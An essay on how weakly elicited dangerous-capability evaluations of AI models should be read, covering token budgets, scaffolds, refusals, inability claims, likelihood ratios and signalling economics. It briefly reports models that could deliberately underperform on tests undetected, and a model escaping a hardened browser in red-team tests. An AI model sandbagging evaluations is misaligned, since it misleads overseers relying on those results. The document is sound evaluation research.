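# Weakly elicited safety evaluations as evidence: what signalling models imply when a cheap further test was available

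## Capability tests, elicitation and the claim that a model is safe

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and publish some of the results. When a model scores low, the developer often presents the score as a reason to think the model is safe, since nobody can use it for something it cannot do. How far the score supports this conclusion depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform well. The score is hardest to interpret when a much better attempt would have cost little and the developer reported none. Economists' models of markets in which the seller knows more than the buyer bear on what a reader of such a report should believe.

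Suppose a developer tests a new model on a set of hacking exercises and lets it use up to 2 million tokens per attempt. A token is a word or part of a word, and the limit covers everything the model reads and writes. The model succeeds in 5% of attempts. The developer decided in advance that a score under 20% would require no extra safeguards, so it announces that the model is below its threshold for dangerous cyber capability. With 50 million tokens per attempt, the same model would have succeeded 30% of the time.

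The 20% line is invented for this example. The other figures come from *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI used them to illustrate how a larger budget could enable a model to cross a threshold. In AISI's own tests, a run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of a hundred exercises would cost roughly $10,000, which is a substantial expense for an academic group but trivial for a company that trains such models.

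### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of large developers' practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers evaluations ranging from exam-style questions that testers can run quickly and automatically to slow, expensive studies in which novices attempt technical tasks with and without the model's help. Nearly all of them use proxy tasks, because the real tasks would be illegal or unsafe. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and testers use its success rate to estimate its ability to attack real networks.

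Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the usual evaluation procedure in *Declare and Justify*. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for each route, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer acts, for instance by withholding the model until it has dealt with the risk. If it cannot, the developer takes the model to be safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this last inference usually goes unstated.

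Developers test both what a model can do and what it tends to do when left to itself. This report examines the inability claim, which is the claim that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. It does not cover tests of a model's tendencies, which raise problems of their own.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common methods. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a problem into parts. They can give it tools, such as a command line or internet access, or have it produce several answers and keep the best. They can also build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model memory and takes it through repeated steps, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. According to research that AISI cites, the gains from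 such methods are comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training.

A model can keep only a limited amount of text in view at once, so a budget of 50 million tokens is of little use unless the scaffold condenses the earlier work. AISI had to add a tool to do this. Testers can also use the same budget in different ways, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains. One long attempt lets the model explore and repair its mistakes, while many short attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If a model has a 5% chance of solving an exercise on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of solving it at least once. For an attacker who can see immediately whether a break-in worked, the 40% may be the more relevant number.

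Benchmarks have no standard token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists publicly reported limits of 16,000 tokens for a medical benchmark, 64,000 for a set of hard academic questions and a million for a benchmark of research-level mathematics.

Further training changes the model itself, not just its prompts or budget. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses to write an exploit will score zero even if it is able to write one. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes it as good practice to keep a test-only version with reduced restrictions, perhaps with additional training in the dangerous skill. Determined users can often get round refusals, so a score that reflects refusals is weak evidence of what those users could obtain.

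The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got and the score it would get with better elicitation. In the hacking example it is 25 percentage points. The weak test is the 2-million-token version, and the strong pass is the same exercises at 50 million tokens, which takes one more affordable round of effort.

### From a score to a claim of inability

The large developers tie their tests to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back a model. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for cyberattacks if, among other things, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, where a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without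 human help, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the earlier document as still the foundation of the company's approach and connects it to new legal duties in California and the European Union.

These thresholds are described in words, so OpenAI links them to numerical test results with "indicative thresholds", which are scores it fixes in advance as signs that a model may have reached a given level. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability, which is an inability claim based on low scores, and recommend no further action. It can also ask for deeper tests.

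Google draws the inference most openly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as an acceptable risk "because it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on fixed test results and more on written arguments for safety, but Anthropic accepts that the case against sabotage by a misaligned model may at first rest heavily on the model's limited capabilities.

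None of this justifies the weak test. OpenAI states that its evaluations should approximate the full capability an adversary could extract, using the highest settings and the best available scaffolds. Google commits to applying appropriate scaffolding and computing power, and it sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. A margin of this kind can make a low score useful evidence even when elicitation was weak. If the developer in the example had set its line at 3% because it knew that a bigger budget might multiply the result, a score of 2% would be much stronger evidence of safety than a score of 5% against a line of 20%. A reader therefore needs to know how the margin compares with the elicitation gap, and a statement that the model is "below threshold" does not show this on its own.

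### Why success and failure carry different weight

A model that completes a task has shown that it can complete it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. Because material from the benchmark might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In further tests by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. It is debatable how well these results carry over to a real attack, but no further test could show that Astra was unable to do what it had already done.

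A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompt, tools and budget used in the test, and changing any of them might reverse the result. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI also describes any one-off attempt at elicitation in its framework as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Barnett and Thiergart argue in their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything the model can do. They seem right that testing cannot prove such a bound, but a failure can still be evidence for one, and some failures are much stronger evidence than others. AISI recommends plotting a model's score against the computing power it used. If the curve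 is still climbing when the test stops, the final score mostly reflects where the testers stopped. If the curve flattened long before, more of the same effort would probably have changed little, though a better scaffold still might.

The severe line is also less damaging for some risks than for others. Where the worry is misuse by people, testers need to get more out of the model than attackers would, but they need not find its absolute limit. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to match their effort to what a realistic adversary could manage with the money and skills available. This seems a sensible standard, and the weak test in the example fails it badly. If a run at 50 million tokens costs $10, almost any attacker with access to the model can afford it. The argument that only an exceptionally capable adversary would have gone further than the testers gets weaker as the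 omitted test gets cheaper.

### The assumptions behind an inability claim

Barnett and Thiergart drew up an explicit list of what has to be true before an evaluation can justify confidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. For a model that already exists, they name the following assumptions, without claiming that the list is complete:

1. *Comprehensive threat modelling.* The evaluators have considered every route by which the model could cause serious harm.
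2. *Proxy task validity.* A model that fails the proxy task could not succeed at the dangerous one. Success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the real thing, and if there is another way to the same end, failing the proxy proves nothing.
3. *Adequate elicitation.* The evaluators have brought out the capabilities that matter for the threat in question.

A developer who uses today's tests to vouch for future models must make seven further assumptions. Developers look for "precursor" abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. They assume that they have covered the threats from the next generation, that the precursors are necessary for the dangerous abilities, and that their proxy tasks measure the precursors properly, with adequate elicitation. They also assume that the gap in computing power between precursor and danger is large enough for a test to fall within it. Finally,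 they assume that the evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable and that the evaluators' forecasts are accurate.

Meeting one assumption does not make up for failing another. The inability claim is unsupported if elicitation is perfect but the proxy task is wrong, or if the proxy task is perfect but the budget runs out too soon. Adequate elicitation is especially suitable for study because a developer can often buy a larger budget or a second round of attempts within a week, at a known price, whereas nobody can buy a complete list of threats. If the developer has not done so, or has not said so, that is a choice, and a reader may be able to learn something from it.

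Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify the elicitation assumption for misuse, particularly if evaluators can do things that outsiders can't, such as retrain the model. They see no current way to justify it for a model acting on its own, since the model might use abilities that no tester found. A model might also underperform deliberately, and more human effort alone may not correct for that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial tests in which the model could underperform undetected.

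### How much a report should change a reader's mind

Since a low score cannot prove inability, the useful question is how far it should move a reader's opinion. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the report is in each of the two cases the reader wants to tell apart:

likelihood ratio = P(report | model is dangerous) ÷ P(report | model is safe)

If the ratio is below one, the report supports safety; if it is above one, the report counts against safety; and if it is exactly one, the report changes nothing. The reader applies the ratio by multiplying it by the odds that the model is dangerous (the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it is not).

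Suppose one house in five in a town has a damp cellar. A surveyor who glances round with a torch reports "no damp" for 95% of dry cellars, but also for 60% of damp ones, because damp is easy to miss. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, so the report lowers the odds of damp from 0.25 (1 to 4) to about 0.16. The buyer's estimate of the probability of damp falls only from 20% to 14%. If the surveyor instead used a moisture meter that gave "no damp" for 95% of dry cellars but only 5% of damp ones, the ratio would be about 0.05, and the same report would lower the estimate from 20% to just over 1%.

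If the seller chooses which result to report, the buyer needs to know more than how accurate each method is. Suppose every seller owns a meter, and sellers of dry houses nearly always quote the reading. A seller who mentions only the glance then looks suspicious, and the ratio for that statement can rise above one even though the glance itself was mild evidence of a dry cellar.

The developer's report of a 5% score could likewise support the claim that its model is safe, count against it, or do neither. It supports the claim if dangerous models would seldom score so low on 2 million tokens, and if the developer would have published the same report whatever a stronger test might have shown. If safe and dangerous models both tend to score about 5% with so few tokens, readers should believe roughly what they believed before. The report counts against the claim if developers with safe models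 would normally have run the 50-million-token version and published the result, because reports without that result would then come disproportionately from developers whose models would have scored worryingly high.

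## How much a cheap elicitation pass reveals

The right reading of the three depends heavily on how often a stronger test would overturn the weak one's result. Several groups have measured this since 2025, mostly by repeating an evaluation with more compute, more attempts or a different scaffold. On hacking tasks, the stronger version usually reveals much more capability for a few dollars a run, but on some other kinds of task it reveals almost nothing new.

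### Longer runs on hacking tasks

AISI ran the study behind the earlier example with Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. Each organisation tested models released in November 2025, along with older ones, on some of its private hacking exercises, under much looser limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns per run, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result.

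The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as ones the models could not solve. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field, while the older ones gained less. AISI warns that its samples are large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that it cannot say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

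Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In the running example, success rose from 5% to 30% over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern held, 100 million tokens would bring the same model to about 35%. No single success rate describes the model's capability, so AISI recommends reporting the success rate at each budget, which it calls a capability curve.

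AISI has also expressed the gap as a time horizon. It estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, fits a curve of the model's success rate against that length, and finds the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models in its later analysis, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

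The 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Many of the human times are also experts' estimates, since AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks. But the horizons at the two budgets differ sevenfold, so the 14-hour figure could be well off and they would still differ.

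AISI attributes the difference to longer tasks needing more tokens, roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. It found this pattern across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter in a test of dangerous capability.

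The clearest case is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A developer who ran the same exercise with 10 million tokens could truthfully have reported zero completions for either model, even though the token limit was the only reason they failed. The network was small and undefended, and the models started with a foothold inside it, so these results do not show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

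### The same experiment outside hacking

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment more widely in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, testing six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The five main benchmarks cover command-line work (TerminalBench), software repair (SWE-Bench Pro), research mathematics (FrontierMath), hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical advice (HealthBench). They also included AISI's existing data on two hacking benchmarks: a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, attempted by ten models, and The Last Ones, attempted by five.

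The elicitation was deliberately simple and used the same scaffold throughout. Each model got a much larger token budget than usual. When its working text grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with the model's own summary. The model could submit answers up to 999 times, or until a second model judged that it had begun repeating the same answer.

Each task ran five times without feedback and five times with it. Without feedback, the system told the model only that it had saved the answer. With feedback, it told the model whether the answer was right, and the run ended once the model got it right. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the feedback was the model's score. The hacking data came only from runs with feedback.

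The table shows how much scores rose on average between the usual published budget and the enlarged one. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where they are in the benchmark's own points. McFadyen and colleagues left the two hacking benchmarks out of this comparison.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
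|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With both conditions pooled, the average gain is close to 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but the spread between models is more than 10 points, so some models gained little and others far more than the average. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems, so a 12-point gain there means solving between one and two more problems.

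For the two software benchmarks, the measured gain depends mostly on the starting token budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured those gains from the top of the usual range, where testers already allow 7 or 16 million tokens. When AISI compared 1 million tokens with 10 million on the same two benchmarks, performance rose by about 25%. These results can both be true because most of the improvement comes before the point where testers with larger budgets stop, so a developer who stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed it.

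Larger token budgets helped newer models more than older ones. With large budgets, the newer models solved harder problems and did so more consistently, though not always with fewer tokens. A developer who tests this year's model with last year's token budget may therefore be running a weaker test than before.

### Retries, prompts, scaffolds and refusals

A larger budget is only one way to get more out of a model. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how far an attacker with very little money could improve a hacking agent without outside help. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a freely downloadable model, on 36 exercises from a competition for high-school students. With a standard scaffold, the model solved 58% of them on a single try.

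The study then tested five ways an attacker could improve the model's performance. The attacker could make repeated attempts, allow more steps in each attempt, have the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure, retrain it on 33 of its own successful runs from a separate set of exercises, or have it redesign its workflow. With eight hours on one high-end graphics chip, which cost less than $36, performance rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, which would put it above roughly 81%. Rewriting the instructions worked best, and repeated attempts also did well.

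The comparison sets several tries against one, so part of the gain comes from trying again. Someone with a copy of a program can attack it a hundred times, starting afresh each time, and will know at once when an attempt works. A live login page that locks the account after a few failures rules out repeated attempts. Wei and colleagues found a smaller benefit when the attacker had only one chance, because the methods still available need more computing in advance. Their headline figure applies to one fairly old model on easy exercises that an attacker can reset and that show immediately whether an attempt succeeded.

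Among newer models, the benefit of a larger budget varies. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran 39 harder hacking challenges three times each, generally with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then calculated what each model would have scored if every run had stopped at $0.80. Spending beyond $0.80 raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 55.6% to 74.4%, a gain of 18.8 percentage points. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 10.3 points. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6, because most of its successful runs cost less than $0.80. DeepSeek v4 Pro showed no gain, but its runs were limited to $0.75, so none could have reached the $0.80 cutoff.

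Spending the same extra $1.30 can add almost nineteen points or fewer than three, depending on the model. A reader who knows only that a developer used a small budget cannot tell which kind of model the developer had.

The largest difference in that study was in GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and it was unrelated to spending. The model first scored 9.4%, refusing 106 of 117 attempts, then scored 87.2% after the researchers' account passed the first tier of OpenAI's verification scheme. Kassianik and colleagues caution that verification may not explain the whole change, since other things may have changed between the runs and a smaller model in the same family scored somewhat lower afterwards. Still, the first score plainly reflected the model's willingness to attempt the tasks more than its ability to do them.

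The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the budget. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on general research tasks that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The first was the common loop in which a model alternates between thinking and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a complete plan before starting. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by about 6.

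The 28-point figure excludes attempts that a software fault spoiled. If those attempts count as failures, the difference falls to 14 points. The basic loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two, so the comparison is imperfect. Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds but found no such rule. On the harder tasks, the cheapest combination of model and scaffold was also the most accurate.

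### What "cheap" means

At AISI's average price of about $10 a run, running each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times would cost about $3,550. This estimate is rough because the price comes from a different selection of models and tasks. Even at AISI's ceiling of $60 a run, the total would be $21,300. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. Kassianik and colleagues spent $42 on GPT-5.5's whole set of 117 runs and $95 on Claude Opus 4.8's.

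Staff time can easily cost more than the tokens. Raising a token limit takes little work once the scaffold can condense a long history, but building a better scaffold takes skilled labour. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models. Scaffold work could also delay a release more, because an engineer has to see why one version failed before writing the next. Testers can run hundreds of attempts in parallel, so a larger token budget need only delay the release by the extra time the slowest run takes.

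Some stronger tests are expensive and slow. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) proposes a trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000 and access to a laboratory, perhaps for three months. A developer needs no special excuse for not running such a trial, but would need one for not raising a token limit.

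Even with tokens there has to be a stopping point. If each doubling of the budget adds about 5 points, taking the model in the running example from 30% to 50% would need about four more doublings, or 800 million tokens and perhaps $160 a run. Critics could always ask for one doubling more. A sensible place to stop is where a realistic attacker would, and Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* offers a way to estimate it. The measure is the expected cost per success:

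expected cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

On one challenge that involved misused cryptography, a leading model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but at $3.81 per run each success cost $224, which many criminals could afford. On a longer attack, the model succeeded in about 4% of runs at $40 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such results as practically solved. It also asks testers who report no successes to say how much they spent before giving up, since failing after spending $10,000 is very different from failing after spending $2.

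The same arithmetic applies to the 5% score in the running example. If cost is proportional to tokens, a run of 2 million tokens costs about 40 cents, so a 5% success rate means about $8 per success. The 5% average could mean that the model solves every exercise one time in twenty, or that it solves a twentieth of the exercises every time. Retries would soon solve nearly everything in the first case, but in the second only a different kind of elicitation could help. A developer can show which is true by publishing results for each task.

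Cost per success matters most when attackers have many targets and lose little by failing. Irregular accepts that this measure is poorly suited to cases where a skilled group, perhaps working for a state, wants to enter one particular system unnoticed. A failed attempt may alert the defenders and close the route for good, so the chance of success on the first few tries matters more than the cost.

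### Where extra effort adds little

The HealthBench results caution against assuming that better elicitation would substantially raise every low score. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and allowing several hundred times as many made almost no difference. Larger budgets also improved defensive security work less predictably than hacking. When Kassianik and colleagues had models investigate a recorded break-in, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. The model made several hundred more tool calls, but these yielded little useful information, often because it had already missed the crucial evidence.

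To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget. If *y* is the score and *B* the largest budget tested, the remaining rate of improvement is

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) ÷ log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak when *g* is below 1. A score that rose from 28% to 30% over the last doubling would have a *g* of about 6.6, well above that line. All ten models were still above it on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the later ones mostly kept improving.

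However, a flat curve describes only one kind of effort, so it doesn't rule out gains from other kinds. HealthBench scores stayed flat with more tokens, but the best of a model's repeated submissions scored well above its first. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed total budget among ten separate attempts instead of using it for one long attempt, the share of HealthBench cases with at least one good answer (one scoring above the middle of all the scores in the study) rose from 50% to 78%. The same change raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but added only about 3 points on FrontierMath and on SWE-Bench Pro.

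Those gains depend on someone being able to pick out the right answer. A run got full credit if any submission was correct, even in the condition without feedback, where the model was not told which one it was. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Real users with unanswered research questions have nobody who can tell the model that its answer is wrong.

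An attacker can often tell whether an exploit worked, because a working exploit gets them into the system. McFadyen and colleagues regard feedback as most realistic where the world supplies this kind of check, such as running a piece of code. The hacking results are therefore less artificial than the examination results, at least for targets that allow repeated failed attempts. By contrast, a novice who follows a model's advice on growing a virus may wait days to learn that something went wrong, and may never learn what. None of these experiments used tasks related to biological weapons, so it would be a mistake to assume that the gap there is 25 points, as in hacking, or nil, as HealthBench might suggest.

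### When a weak test is enough

A developer does not always need the strong pass. If the model scores so far below the threshold that no known improvement in elicitation would carry it across, the weak test can settle the matter. The condition is

weak score + largest plausible gain < threshold

Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model scores 5%. The largest gain from a scaffold in Starace's study was 28 points, and the largest gain from extra spending in the study by Kassianik and colleagues was about 19. Adding both would bring the model to about 52%, still below the threshold. If the threshold is 20%, as in the running example, this argument fails whatever the model scores, because a 28-point gain would take even a model that scored zero past it.

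The sum is only a guide, because the two gains come from different models and different tasks and might not simply add up. A scaffold that manages memory well makes a large budget more useful, so the two together could be worth more than the sum. Refusals have to be eliminated first, since a jump from 9% to 87% would exceed nearly any margin. A score of zero needs particular suspicion. On The Last Ones, no model finishes with fewer than 30 million tokens, so strong and weak models alike have zero completions at 10 million, which gives no indication of how far either is from success.

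For these reasons the margin argument works best with tests that are much easier than the dangerous activity itself. The developer can then set the threshold at a high score, and a model that falls far short of it has failed at something any dangerous model ought to manage. Righetti observes that a model that fails the existing biology tests is "probably safe", although one that passes may or may not be dangerous. In one such test, models had to work out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong, and they did much worse than researchers with doctorates. A model that cannot do this is unlikely to guide a beginner through making a weapon.

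That seems right, but only if the model had a fair chance at the easy test. Righetti notes that the human experts in his example could use tools and the models could not. The models might have done considerably better with web search or with further training on similar questions. An easy test makes the margin larger, but elicitation is still needed.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the condition in terms of the likelihood ratio. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a test procedure brings out the harmful behaviour when the model is dangerous, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so when the model is safe. If the procedure fails *n* times in a row, and the trials are independent, then

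likelihood ratio = ((1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀))ⁿ

With *q*₁ at 90% and *q*₀ at 10%, a single failure gives a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, which is strong evidence of safety. If the testers withhold the necessary tools, so that even a dangerous model would succeed only 15% of the time, the ratio becomes 0.85 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.94, and the failure is hardly evidence at all. The reported score might be identical in both cases. How much a failure counts depends on how confident we are that the same procedure would have succeeded on a model that had the capability.

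Developers can check how much a weak test reveals by running it on a model already known to be capable. AISI's data happen to include such a check. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking exercises on every attempt, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. A new model that failed all six under the same limit would almost certainly be weaker than Mythos Preview, but it might still solve them with more tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed it. The weak test therefore detects a capability that comes easily to a model, but cannot rule out one that takes more tokens to elicit.

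A margin can also shrink after the test, as people learn to get more out of the same model. How much this matters depends on how the model is released. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can monitor its use, repeat the test when a better scaffold appears and restrict access if the result changes. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run and retrain it, and nobody can recall it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore calls for elicitation testing before release in such cases. The margin for an open model has to cover whatever its users will discover for as long as they keep copies.

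## Costly signals and why spending alone proves little

Signalling models, which economists have studied for half a century, imply that heavy spending on testing should make a reader trust a developer more only if the same testing would have been more expensive, or riskier, for a developer whose model was dangerous. Without that difference, the reader has no reason to assume that a company with something to hide would have spent less.

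### Education as a signal

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who can see how much education applicants have but cannot tell how productive they are until some time after hiring them. In Spence's example, education does not make anyone better at the job, yet the employer can use it to identify exactly who is productive.

There are two types of worker. One is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive worker *y* and the more productive worker only *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as fees. Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least *y\** of education is worth 2, and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Workers then choose either no education or exactly *y\**, since any other amount costs more without raising the wage. Their choices depend on two comparisons:

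- The less productive worker goes without if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means that *y\** is more than 1.
- The more productive worker pays for it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means that *y\** is less than 2.

If the employer sets the bar at 1.5, a less productive worker who cleared it would keep only 0.5 after costs, against 1 for not trying. A more productive worker keeps 1.25 by clearing it, so only the more productive workers get the education. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, in which the two types behave differently, nobody gains by switching, and experience after hiring confirms what the employer believed.

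Education works as a signal because it costs the productive workers less. Spence calls that condition necessary but not sufficient. For example, if education were available only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would cost too little to deter the less productive workers from getting it, and three would cost the productive workers more than they would gain from the higher wage.

Now suppose that *y* units of education cost everyone *y*, and that half the applicants are of each type. The employer assumes that anyone below the bar is worth 1 and that those who clear it are an average mix, worth 1.5. Everyone will clear any bar below 0.5, because doing so costs less than the 0.5 in wages they would otherwise lose. All the applicants then look alike, so the employer learns nothing. This is a pooling equilibrium, and it can last indefinitely. Spence concludes that a job requirement can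 be stable and still convey no information.

### Why the testing bill does not separate developers

For a safety report, the two types are developers with safe models and developers with dangerous ones, and the signal is the strong pass. A token costs the same for both types. A dangerous model may even cost less to test, because a run often stops when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into the practice system early uses fewer tokens than one that keeps failing until its budget runs out.

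Suppose being thought safe is worth 100 to a developer, being thought dangerous is worth nothing, and the strong pass costs 1. Readers can see that the developer paid for the test but not the result, and they take the payment as proof of safety. Whether its model is safe or dangerous, a developer nets 99 by paying and nothing by not paying, so both types pay. Readers who understand this will return to their earlier beliefs. If they thought the model 80% likely to be safe, and that degree of trust is worth 80, each developer ends up with 79, which is one less than if nobody had expected the spending. Each still has to pay if readers would treat a developer who didn't as dangerous.

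A higher price would not help. At 60 both types would still pay, and at 120 neither would. No price would lead only the developers with safe models to pay, because all developers face the same price and the same reward.

In Spence's job market, an employer with mistaken beliefs finds out when the new staff start work. Readers of safety reports get much less feedback of this kind. If nobody tries to misuse a dangerous model, or nobody traces an attack back to it, readers may go on believing for years that heavy spending indicates safety.

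A low published score is still better evidence of inability when the evaluation had a larger budget, but only because the testing was more thorough. The score would be equally strong evidence if a donor had paid for the same testing.

Similar doubts apply to other signs of care that developers offer. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that declarations of ethical commitment cannot signal good intent on their own, and proposes asking how hard any signal would be to send without doing what it is supposed to indicate. In the model in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), a piece of work distinguishes the better sender only if producing it would cost the worse sender at least as much as the worse sender would gain by imitation. AI assistance can lower that cost, which makes the signal easier to fake and can bring back pooling. A long, polished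 safety report may therefore stop distinguishing careful companies if careless ones can have a model draft it.

### How publishing the result changes the choice

Suppose instead that a developer who runs the strong pass has to publish the result. A safe model gets a low score, and its developer nets 100 − 1 = 99. A dangerous model has a 10% chance of scoring low anyway. The other 90% of the time the test exposes it, and its developer loses 50 through lost sales, delay or the cost of new safeguards. The expected payoff from running the test is

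0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 − 1 = 10 − 45 − 1 = −36

A developer with a dangerous model does better by skipping the test and accepting zero. Only developers with safe models run it, just as only productive workers got the education in Spence's example. The fee explains almost none of this difference, since the developer with the dangerous model would still expect to lose 35 if the test were free. The two types choose differently because the developer with the dangerous model bears almost all the risk of a bad result.

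The outcome depends on the numbers, as a few variations show. The weak test in the last row costs 0.04, in proportion to the tokens it uses, and misses a dangerous model 60% of the time.

| What readers see | Loss if exposed | Safe model's developer | Dangerous model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the spending, which they take as proof | none | 99 | 99 |
| The strong pass result | 50 | 99 | −36 |
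| The strong pass result | none | 99 | 9 |
| The weak test result | 50 | about 100 | about 40 |

If exposure carries no penalty, a developer with a dangerous model will run the strong pass. The published score would still be informative, since only one dangerous model in ten would get a low one, but readers could no longer infer anything from a developer's willingness to be tested. Willingness to take the weak test is equally uninformative even when exposure does carry a penalty, because a developer with a dangerous model has a good enough chance of a low score to take the risk. Of the developers who did so, 60% would get a low score. At these stakes, they will take any test with more than a 34% chance of missing the danger. Better elicitation therefore helps readers both by making a low score harder to get by luck and by discouraging developers with dangerous models from running the test.

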